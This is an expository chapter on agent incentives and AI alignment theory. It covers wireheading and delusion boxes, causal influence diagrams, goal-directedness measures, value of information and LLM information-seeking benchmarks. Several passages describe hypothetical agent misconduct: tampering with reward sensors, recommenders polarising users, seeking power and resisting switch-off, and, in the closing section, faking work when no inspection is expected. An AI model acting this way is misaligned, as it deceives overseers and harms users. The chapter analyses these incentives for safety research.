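Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they did not have full proofs. Their agents also have unlimited computing power and know how to program the box. But the main argument doesn't depend on these details. If a utility function depends only on percepts, then an agent that can easily produce the right percepts has no reason to produce the events that would normally cause them.

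*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simpler formal version of the problem, which separates the reward the agent earns from the reward it observes. Each state of the world has an "inner reward", and a self-delusion function turns this into the observed reward. The two are equal in an ordinary state, but if the agent has altered its reward sensor to always report 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the inner reward is. The agent can learn only from the observed reward, although its designers care about the inner reward.

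### Utility based on a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes the delusion box as a formal version of *wireheading*, a term that comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Hibbard thinks people can avoid such traps because their motives concern more than what they currently perceive. He gives the example of his dogs, which he could neither see nor hear as he wrote, but which he inferred were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about them, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they are.

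Hibbard builds this into an agent in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, choosing the program q that best explains what has happened, with a preference for short programs. It then computes utility from the states of the world according to that model. It can't be sure which sequence of states, z, has actually occurred, so it averages over the possibilities:

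u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here u_q(h, z) is the utility of the history h if the world went through the states z, and P(z | h, q) is the probability that it did, according to the model. Suppose a taxi gets 1 point if the passenger is at the station and 0 otherwise. If its cameras show the passenger on the station steps, its model might give this a probability of 0.95, so the utility is 0.95. Suppose instead that the taxi tapes a photograph of this scene over its camera. The image is the same, but the history also contains the action of taping up the photograph, so the model treats the image as no evidence and the utility is much lower.

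In Hibbard's main example, the environment consists of three bits, each true or false. At each step, the second bit takes the first's old value and the third takes the second's. The first bit becomes true if exactly one of the other two was true at the previous step, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. The agent can see only the first and third bits. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that lets it replace what it sees with values it chooses. It gets a point at each step if one of its actions matches the hidden second bit.

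The designer can't refer to the hidden bit by name, since the agent starts without a model. Instead, the utility function describes it as "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent has to find something in its learned model that fits. During a training period, the agent sees its two observed bits go through a seven-step cycle. Two bits have only four combinations, so they can't produce such a cycle by themselves, and the agent infers that a third bit exists.

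Hibbard proved that an agent with this model will leave the delusion switch alone. The hidden bit always equals the first bit one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. If the agent covers its sensors, it has to calculate the first bit instead, and each calculation may miss a random flip. It would be right 99 per cent of the time after one step without looking, about 72 per cent after 70 steps, and no more often than a coin toss in the long run. Fake percepts of a match don't help, because the agent gets points only for actually matching the bit.

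This is consistent with the delusion box results because they concern utility functions that depend only on percepts. In Hibbard's version, utility also depends on the agent's actions, so the agent can take into account that it has covered its own sensors.

The approach has several limits, most of which Hibbard states himself. He gives examples but doesn't prove that the approach works for a broad class of agents. If the environment is completely predictable and the agent already knows its rules, the agent has no reason to keep observing it. The designer also has to know enough about the world to write a description that fits exactly one thing in a model that doesn't exist yet. This is easy for a hidden bit. Hibbard suggests that a real agent might have the goal "John Smith is healthy", but the agent would have to recognise John Smith and health, and it might choose something that matches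 the description but isn't what the designer meant.

The agent's model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. It argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading.

### What an agent gains from observing and from influencing

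The delusion box is one case of the general question of what an agent with a given goal would gain by influencing some part of its surroundings. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed how to answer this question using a *causal influence diagram*, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. One node represents the agent's decision, and one or more others represent the utility that the agent maximises. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it decides.

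A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In their example, an applicant's race affects which school she attended, the school affects the quality of her education, and that quality affects her grades. Gender affects none of these. The program sees each applicant's school and gender and tries to predict her grades accurately.

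The school is useful to the program, but gender is not. Race would add nothing either, since it affects grades only through the school, which is already an input. Even so, every optimal program will give some applicants a different prediction than if their race had been different, because their school would then have been different too. Everitt and colleagues call this a *response incentive*, meaning that the agent's best decision depends on the variable, whether or not the agent observes it. The university can remove this incentive by hiding the school from the program. Race then has value of information, so the program would use it if given access.

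To find out which variables an agent gains by influencing, one has to distinguish those that would be useful to control from those the agent can control. A taxi would benefit from stopping the rain, but it cannot. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its own utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility.

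Their second example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions. Controlling the original opinions would be useful to the system, but no arrow leads to them from its decision. Arrows do lead from the decision to the influenced opinions and on to the clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence what the user thinks. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the system a reason to show posts that stir up strong emotions.

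Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the system can show a calm post, which leaves the user's opinions as they were, or an inflammatory one, which polarises them. The probabilities of a click are:

| | Calm post | Inflammatory post |
|---|---|---|
| User with original opinions | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| User with polarised opinions | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The calm post gets a click with probability 0.30. The inflammatory post polarises the user and then gets a click with probability 0.50, so the system shows the inflammatory post. We can test whether influencing opinions is part of how the system succeeds by supposing that it shows the same post but the user's opinions don't change. The probability of a click is then 0.25, which is lower than for the calm post, so the system chooses the inflammatory post only because it polarises the user.

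Everitt and colleagues propose that the system instead aim for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system still tries to show posts that the user would like, but the chain of arrows from posts to utility no longer passes through the influenced opinions. In the example, the system now compares 0.30 with 0.25 and shows the calm post.

The new goal works only if the prediction is about the original user. If engineers trained the model on people who had already read a series of inflammatory posts, the prediction would include the effect of those posts. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. The new goal removes the incentive to change the user's opinions, but they can still change as a side effect. If the user would click on inflammatory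 posts with probability 0.35 even with their original opinions, the system would show those posts under either goal and polarise the user.

The same test applies to rewards. If an agent's actions can affect the sensor that reports its reward, the sensor lies on a chain from the decision to the utility, and the agent has an incentive to control it. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward.

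A diagram shows where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Whoever draws it also has to know the causes and effects, which is easier for the parts that engineers design than for users' opinions. The method doesn't cope well with causal relationships that change over time, and the theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover only a single decision by an optimal agent with a known goal. Training may instead produce a system that does well at the designers' objective during training while pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. Insects, for example, help to run complex colonies through instincts that evolution gave them, without having the colony's success as a goal.

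### How large the goal is

Even two goals about the world can favour very different behaviour if one is much larger in scope than the other. Suppose a taxi's final goal is to get one passenger to the station within 20 minutes. More money, computing power or influence over the city council would hardly help, because the trip would be over before the taxi could use them. Now suppose its final goal is to keep travel times in the whole city as low as possible for the next 30 years. Influence over the council would then be very useful, and so would preventing people from switching the taxi off.

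A goal therefore gives an agent a reason to seek lasting influence only if the goal extends far enough in time and space for that influence to help achieve it. The agent also has to be able to recognise this and plan accordingly. The goal's content matters too, since an agent with the large-scale goal of staying under human control might never try to gain power, however capable it was.

AI systems may develop large goals even if people train them on small tasks. Evolution never selected people for caring about what happens centuries later or on the other side of the world, yet some people devote their lives to such things. Similarly, a goal that a system learned in a small environment could expand when the system works in a larger one, particularly if the goal is general, such as "accumulate resources". Developers may encourage this, since an AI system that managed a company would need goals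 that extend years ahead.

### Does every system have a goal?

The systems discussed so far had goals because someone stipulated them. It is harder to say when an existing system has a goal, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. Shah uses this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* to object to a common argument about advanced AI.

The argument starts from *coherence*. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade up. A trader can take her from an apple to a cherry to a banana and back to an apple, leaving her three pence poorer with the same fruit. Several theorems generalise this by showing that if an agent's choices don't maximise expected utility for any utility function, another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A very intelligent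 agent would avoid such mistakes, or at least those that people could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Such maximisers seem dangerous, so it seems to follow that very intelligent agents are dangerous.

Shah replies that any policy can be described as maximising expected utility. For a given policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around, which maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

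The construction can fail if an agent is able to make its own future longer, because the agent might gain by departing from the policy once, giving up a point now to collect more later. If the utility function gives no points after the first departure, this incentive disappears and the function again fits any policy.

Shah's objection is correct, so the theorems alone can't show that intelligent systems will pursue goals in the world. The twitching creature doesn't seek resources or resist being switched off. If its motors fail, it does nothing to repair them, because it isn't trying to keep twitching. The worrying conclusion requires the further premise that the system's preferences are about outcomes.

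But there are good reasons to expect that premise to be true of many AI systems. Developers often train systems by scoring what they achieve, and a system that trades in circles or wastes its effort will score badly. Such training favours policies that steer towards outcomes over policies that fit only some peculiar function of their own histories. Shah leaves room for this, since he argues only against inferring goals from intelligence and treats the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate matter. AI Impacts' title goes further, suggesting that coherence itself pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. For example, a system with some goals could get rid of behaviour that conflicts with them because doing so would help it achieve them.

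The construction also shows that a useful definition of having a goal must exclude utility functions that don't help us predict behavior. We can write down the creature's utility function only if we already know every twitch it will make. By contrast, the short description "it is trying to get to the station" lets us predict what a taxi will do at junctions where nobody has yet observed it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

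The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict what a system will do: treat it as having beliefs and desires, and assume it will do what is rational given them. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. One can also predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up or from what its designer meant it to do. In his view, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires. The intentional stance works well for people and animals because we already have a good idea of what they are likely to want. It is less clear how to start with a neural network, whose goals, if it has any, may be unfamiliar.

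Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned a similar idea into a statistical test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). An observer compares the hypothesis that a system is a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs by a fixed rule, with the hypothesis that it is an *agent*, which chooses actions because they serve a goal. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it with Bayes' rule while watching the system behave.

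A simplified example shows why such a test can give an answer despite Shah's construction. A robot moves through a grid and can go in four directions from each square. Suppose the device explanation assigns each direction a probability of 1/4. The agent explanation allows 100 equally likely target squares and, for the right target, assigns each of the robot's moves a probability of 1/2, because usually two directions bring it closer. After 10 moves towards one target, the agent explanation makes the observed moves at least 2^10/100, or about 10, times as probable as the device explanation does. After 20 moves, the factor is more than 10,000. A utility function that rewards exactly those 20 moves also fits the robot's behaviour, but there are about a trillion such functions, one for each 20-move sequence, so each has a tiny prior probability.

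Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which explanations the observer considers and how probable the observer initially thinks they are. This is why the paper's subtitle describes the definition of agency as "relative".

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. To test this, one changes what the system's actions do and checks whether its policy changes. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition, although some textbooks count it as one. But if the engineers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

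A trained neural network raises the same issue. If its policy no longer changes after training, it may fail the test even though the training process passes. But if the network detects during a task that its actions have unexpected effects, and changes what it does, it is adapting without further training. Only testing a particular system would show which of these it does.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, allowing for some mistakes, than by guessing at random. Suppose a taxi repeatedly chooses between two roads, one of which gets the passenger there sooner. If it always takes the faster road, the assumption that it pursues a quick arrival predicts every choice, and the taxi scores one bit per choice. If it takes the faster road 90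 per cent of the time, it scores about 0.53 bits per choice. If it takes each road half the time, it scores zero.

This measure has to be applied to a particular goal or set of goals, such as those that depend only on arrival times. If any function of the history could serve as a goal, every deterministic policy would get the top score, as Shah's construction implies. The measure also doesn't separate what a system is trying to do from what it can do. A taxi with a bad map might choose the wrong road half the time while trying its best to arrive quickly, and it would get the same score as a taxi that didn't care when it arrived.

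*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability by measuring how far it uses the abilities it has towards a goal that someone gives it. The evaluation tests the model on smaller parts of a task, then checks whether it does as well on the whole task as those abilities would allow. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of unknown height. Separate tests show that it can measure blocks accurately by measuring several times, and that it can pick the tallest from a list. If it then measures each block only once and builds a mediocre tower, lack of ability doesn't explain the result. Psychologists face a similar problem with people, and some of their tests look at how long someone persists with a task.

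The tasks required models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to gather information, exert mental effort and carry out plans. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and later ones may well do better.

A test of this kind answers only part of the safety question. It shows how hard a model works towards a goal that a person gave it, which is also what makes the model useful. It doesn't show whether the model has some other final goal that nobody gave it, and a tester can't calculate a score for a goal she hasn't thought of. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that there is no objective way to measure goal-directedness. Every method here does depend to some extent on the observer, who may choose the goals to consider, their initial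 probabilities or where the system ends. But once the observer has made these choices, the robot's 20 moves towards one square are much better evidence of a goal than 20 random moves would be.

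## Acquiring information through action

An agent can often serve its goal better by gathering information before it commits to an action. The *value of information* is the gain in expected outcome from seeing a percept before choosing an action. Howard (1966), an engineer at Stanford University, showed how to calculate it. He thought that Claude Shannon's information theory, which engineers use to analyse communication, was little help with decisions because it is based only on probabilities. In that theory, news of two equally unlikely events carries the same amount of information, even if one is the loss of your life savings and the other is trivial.

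### What a percept is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between a risky option, which yields 100 or loses 40 with equal probability, and a safe option, which yields 20. The risky option is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 on average, so an agent that can't see the outcome in advance chooses it. Now suppose the agent can look at how the risky option will turn out before it chooses. It takes the risky option if it sees a win and the safe option if it sees a loss, so it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. The percept is therefore worth up to 30. The agent should look if looking reduces its payoff by 10, but not if looking reduces it by 35.

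In general, if e is a possible percept, a is an action, u is the outcome and E means "expected value",

value of information = Σₑ P(e) · [max over a of E(u | a, e)] − max over a of E(u | a)

In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each percept. In the second, it has to pick one action without knowing which percept it would have seen.

An unreliable percept is worth less. If a forecast of the risky option's outcome is right 80 per cent of the time, the agent expects 72 from the risky option after a good forecast and −12 after a bad one. It therefore takes the risky option after a good forecast and the safe 20 after a bad one, and expects 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 20 = 46. Without a forecast it would expect 30, so the forecast is worth 16. A forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time still carries some information about the outcome, but it is worth nothing because it can't change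 what the agent does. Even after a bad forecast, the risky option is worth 23 on average, which is more than the safe 20, so the agent takes the risk either way.

The value of a percept also depends on what the agent will be able to see later. For the taxi at the fork, the best fixed plan was worth 7 points and the best policy 8.4, so being able to look at the bridge before crossing is worth 1.4 points. Suppose the taxi could also learn from a traffic report at the fork whether a lorry is blocking the bridge. It would take the ring road if there was a lorry and the bridge road if not, which is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8 points. The report adds 1.8 points for a taxi that must choose its whole route at the fork, but only 0.4 for one that will look at the bridge anyway.

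Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. The lowest bidder wins, and the company is unsure both of what the work will cost and of its rivals' lowest bid. In dollars, we can say that the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and the rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2 million. The company's best blind bid is $1.25 million, which brings an expected profit of about $281,000. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number:

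| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $281,000 | – |
| Its own cost | $292,000 | $10,000 |
| The rivals' lowest bid | $563,000 | $281,000 |
| Both | $583,000 | $302,000 |

The rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows the rivals' bid can always win by bidding slightly less, and can stay out when the price is too low. A company that knows only the cost can avoid contracts that would lose money, but doesn't know how to win the others. Knowing both is worth about $10,000 more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knows both never makes a loss.

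The value of a clairvoyant's information is an upper limit on what any real investigation can be worth. If perfect knowledge of the cost is worth about $10,000, the company shouldn't pay accountants $20,000 to estimate it.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out in 1957 that it is hard to say why a rational agent should never turn down free information, though the principle may seem obvious. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and many others about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is unclear why a gambler should prefer the second.

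In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof that an agent does at least as well on average if it makes a free observation before choosing. An agent that chooses without observing has to take the same action whatever the observation would have shown. An agent that observes first can take the best action for each result, so its action is at least as good as the other agent's given that result. Since this holds for every result, it also holds on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the observing agent to a government that can set a different tax regime in each US state. That government can do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, since it could always choose the same regime for every state.

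The expected gain is more than zero unless a single action is best whatever the result, as with the forecast that was right 55 per cent of the time. A particular tip may still mislead the gambler. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in a note that lay unpublished in Cambridge until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson also published a closely related argument in 1931.

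Good's theorem assumes that making the observation takes no money or time, means missing no other opportunities, and does not affect anything that determines how well the agent's actions turn out. The agent must maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it must expect to keep doing so after the observation. The proof also assumes that the possible results are mutually exclusive, so that the agent learns exactly one of them. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that only makes a proposition more or less probable, such as a glimpse of something in poor light.

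Most of the known counterexamples break one of these conditions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can find out who the villain is before she decides. She would rather not know, because the information, though free, would spoil the novel and make one of her options worse. According to Wheeler, Bayesians have traditionally held that all apparent exceptions involve a hidden drawback of this kind.

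Ahmed and Salow have a stranger case, in which getting information doesn't seem to require any sacrifice. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three numbers are even, so she thinks the hand is probably on an even number, although it is on an odd one. Whenever the hand is on an even number, she thinks it is probably on an odd one. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or on "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. She will sensibly refuse both bets if she doesn't look, but she will buy the losing one if she does.

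Ahmed and Salow argue that she can't work out the answer from the fact that only position 53 would leave her with exactly those three possibilities, because she would need sharper eyesight to tell exactly which three she has been left with. Philosophers disagree about whether this account of inexact perception is right, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that it isn't obviously wrong. If they are right, an agent can be better off not looking when it can't tell precisely what information it has received from its sensors.

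For AI agents, the conditions about resource use and side effects are likely to matter more. Looking takes time and computing power, so an agent has to choose what to look at. *Active perception* means letting the current activity determine what to sense, when and in how much detail. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Guardian, a patient-monitoring system from the 1990s that changed which data it inspected as the patient's condition changed.

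Acquiring information can also change how other people behave. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that competitors may react when someone experiments. In Howard's example, the rivals might change their bid if they discovered that the company had seen it, and the company would then have paid for a number that was no longer correct.

### Choosing which data to gather

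So far, the agent has only had to decide whether to look. It can gain much more by choosing where to look, particularly if it can choose again after each result. In machine learning, this is called *active learning*.

Suppose an agent has to find the melting point of a new material to within one degree, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. In each test, the agent heats a sample to some temperature and sees whether it melts. If it picks temperatures at random, most tests will be far from the melting point and add nothing to what it already knows. After n random tests, the closest tested temperatures above and below the melting point are about 2,000/n degrees apart on average, so the agent needs on the order of 1,000 tests.

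If the agent instead starts at 500 degrees and the sample melts, it can rule out everything above 500 and try 250 next. Each test halves the remaining range, and 2^10 is 1,024, so ten tests are enough. To locate the melting point a thousand times more precisely, the agent would need on the order of a million random tests, but only ten additional tests if it chooses them this way.

The advantage comes from following a policy, which lets the agent use the result of each test to choose the next temperature. If it followed a plan instead, and had to fix all the temperatures in advance, it could do no better than space them evenly, and it would need 999 tests.

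The saving also depends on the problem. It is so large here because the agent can infer the results of many tests from one. If a sample melts at 500 degrees, it would also melt at 600. To find out which of 1,000 unrelated light bulbs work, the agent would have to test every bulb, and the order wouldn't matter. If some tests give the wrong result, the agent has to repeat them, so it needs more than ten tests.

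*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay about whether AI systems should be restricted to giving information, gives the ability to acquire information through action as one reason to expect agents to outperform passive systems even at answering questions. For example, a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would. The essay's general argument resembles Good's theorem. An agent can do anything a passive system can, because it can always refrain from acting, and it can also act when that would help. The essay adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

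The argument is sound within limits, but the essay counts many different things as actions, including choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which stored examples to learn from. A system can do all of these without affecting anything outside the computer, whereas melting samples uses up material and could start a fire. A system that cannot act on the outside world can therefore still get some of the benefit of choosing its own data, as long as somebody has already collected the data it would choose.

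### What observation leaves open

Some questions can't be answered by collecting more data of the same kind. Suppose a maintenance robot has years of records about a pump and a fan. Each is on half the time, and whenever one is on, the other is on with probability 0.9. The pump may be driving the fan, the fan may be driving the pump, or a hidden timer may be driving both. Any of the three could produce exactly these records, so another ten years of records wouldn't show which is correct.

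The robot can settle the question by intervening, which means setting one of the machines itself and overriding whatever normally controls it. The three explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Fan is on when the records show the pump on | Fan is on after the robot switches the pump on | Pump is on after the robot switches the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump drives the fan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
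| The fan drives the pump | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A timer drives both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the fan drives the pump, forcing the pump on does not affect the fan, which is still on half the time. Suppose the robot switches the pump on at ten random moments and finds the fan on nine times. This result is about 40 times as probable if the pump drives the fan as it is under either of the other explanations. Another ten trials, in which the robot switches on the fan instead, would distinguish between those two.

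Observation can sometimes reveal causes. If the records showed that the fan always starts a second after the pump, we could rule out the fan as the pump's driver. A record of somebody else's interventions is as informative as one's own, provided that it shows which changes were interventions. If an engineer had switched the pump on at random times and written down what the fan did, the robot could read her notes instead of running the experiment itself.

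### Learning how to experiment

Language models learn mostly from text that others wrote, so some researchers doubted that they could learn much about causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system that only fits patterns in observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether such a system could at least learn how to experiment. They compared this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook about past experiments.

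In Lampinen and colleagues' simplest test, the environment had five variables, A to E, with causal links that changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible, and used these observations to choose the best intervention. The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate recordings of the expert. The network did not act during training, and D did not influence E in any of the recordings.

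They then let the network act in new environments in which D was the main influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and used it, earning nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating the earlier action that had given the best value or relying on correlations. It performed this well only when it could intervene during the test rather than just watch.

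In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered, and the network learned to experiment on those five even when it had never seen that combination. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. They gave it four written examples of experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. In the examples, the answer was always one of the same two features, but the model could still identify the third when that was the answer, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning.

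These results are consistent with the point about the pump and the fan. The network learned a strategy passively, from recordings of the expert's real interventions, but it had to carry out its own experiments to learn about each new environment. Lampinen and colleagues warn that their environments were small and simple, and they expect systems that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies.

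Two years later, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* that imitating good questions doesn't always work. They trained two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 on questions that had brought the smaller version closer to solving a puzzle. In one of their three tasks, a number-guessing game, this training reduced the score to zero. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but the expert in the 2023 experiments followed a nearly perfect strategy, while the training questions in 2025 came from a model that was bad at the task.

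### Tests of information-seeking

Most tests of language models supply all the information needed to reach the answer. Zhou and colleagues call this *passive reasoning*. In *active reasoning*, the model has to obtain some of the information itself. Their benchmark, AR-Bench, contains murder mysteries in which the model questions five suspects, puzzles it has to solve by asking yes-or-no questions, and a game of guessing a four-digit number.

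The number game uses a secret number with four different digits, so there are 5,040 possibilities. After each guess, the model is told how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. A good strategy always finds the number within seven guesses. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, found it in only 35 per cent of games with 25 rounds each. Undergraduates did much better. More rounds helped little. The open model Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 8 per cent of games with 25 rounds and 18 per cent with 100.

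The models did badly partly because they asked poor questions. In the murder mysteries, they asked suspects whether they had noticed anything unusual when they could have asked about the murder weapon. In the number game, they kept repeating digits they should already have ruled out. They also made poor use of the answers. GPT-4o misread the feedback in 61 per cent of the number games it lost. A low score on AR-Bench therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at seeking information. The results also cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

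A more recent pair of benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, also seems to separate the two abilities. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

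| Benchmark | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (release) | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% |

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so the gap in early 2026 was striking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both benchmarks, tested the model with its Standard harness, the software that connects models from different developers to the games on equal terms. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the Foundation also reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model can see.

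The difference between scores on the two benchmarks reflects more than the difficulty of seeking information, because the games are not interactive versions of the puzzles. A player also has to work out the goal, remember what happened many moves ago and plan ahead, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. A model might make the most informative move and still lose because it forgets the result. GPT-6 Astra's two scores illustrate this, since they differ even though the games were equally interactive with both harnesses. For the same reason, the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent doesn't show how much better models have become at seeking information in particular.

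*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses, and changes only whether the model receives all the facts or has to ask for some of them. The model receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, usually simulated, knows a few further facts, for example that one vehicle has to be back at the depot by 10:00. The model can ask the operator questions before it submits a plan. In the control condition, the first message contains all of the hidden facts.

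Tang and colleagues tested four leading models. Between 5 and 28 per cent of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out when they had all the facts, compared with between 58 and 98 per cent when they had to ask for them. On a scale from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an impossible one, the best model's average rose from 0.03 to 0.60, so planning itself was not the main difficulty.

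The test also shows whether models ask about the right things. For each hidden fact, an optimisation program calculates how much the model could lose by not knowing it. This measure uses the worse case where Howard's uses the average, but both are zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true. In a task about blending sweets, for example, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the profit without changing the best recipe, so there is no point in asking about it, whereas the price of maltose does change the recipe. Tang and colleagues paired facts that matter with similar-sounding facts that don't, such as the return time of another vehicle that would have been back early anyway. The models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the others, so they were only slightly better than someone asking indiscriminately.

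The test is harder than an ordinary conversation because the operator answers only questions about specific items, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. A helpful colleague would probably answer that question, but without the rule a model could use it to obtain all of the facts at once. In a smaller trial with human operators, who were told to follow the same rule, 33 per cent of one model's first plans were impossible, compared with 6 per cent when it had all the facts. The model could revise a rejected plan up to twice, after which only 8 per cent were still impossible. Being told that a plan is wrong is also a percept, but outside a test the model may receive it only after the plan has failed, for example when nurses have not turned up.

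Models often don't ask for information they lack. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. In those cases, models usually guessed what the user meant and answered. They asked for clarification less than 11 per cent of the time, and large models were not clearly better than small ones.

Current models are therefore much worse at seeking information than at using it, at least when they have to get it from a person. Relying on this weakness as a safety measure would be unwise. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix it, since an assistant that asks the right question is more useful than one that guesses.

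### Information about overseers

Howard joked that his bidding problem had put a dollar value on industrial espionage. His point also applies to AI agents, because some of the most valuable information for an agent can be about the people or programs that check its work.

Suppose an agent has to verify the addresses in a customer database. Verifying them properly earns 5 points. Faking the work earns 10 points if nobody inspects it and loses 20 if somebody does, and half of all jobs are inspected. An agent that maximises points and doesn't know whether there will be an inspection expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 points from faking, so it does the work. If it can find out in advance, it fakes the work when there is no inspection and does it properly when there is one, for an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points. This information is worth 2.5 points to the agent, but it means the employer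 gets faked work half the time.

Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that the employer benefits, because it concerns only the utility of the agent that acquires the information. The result also depends on the agent's final goal. An agent whose goal is an accurate database would verify the addresses whether or not anyone inspected them, so it gains nothing from knowing the inspection schedule. This gives developers a possible warning sign, because an agent that spends effort finding out when people are watching probably expects to behave differently when they aren't.

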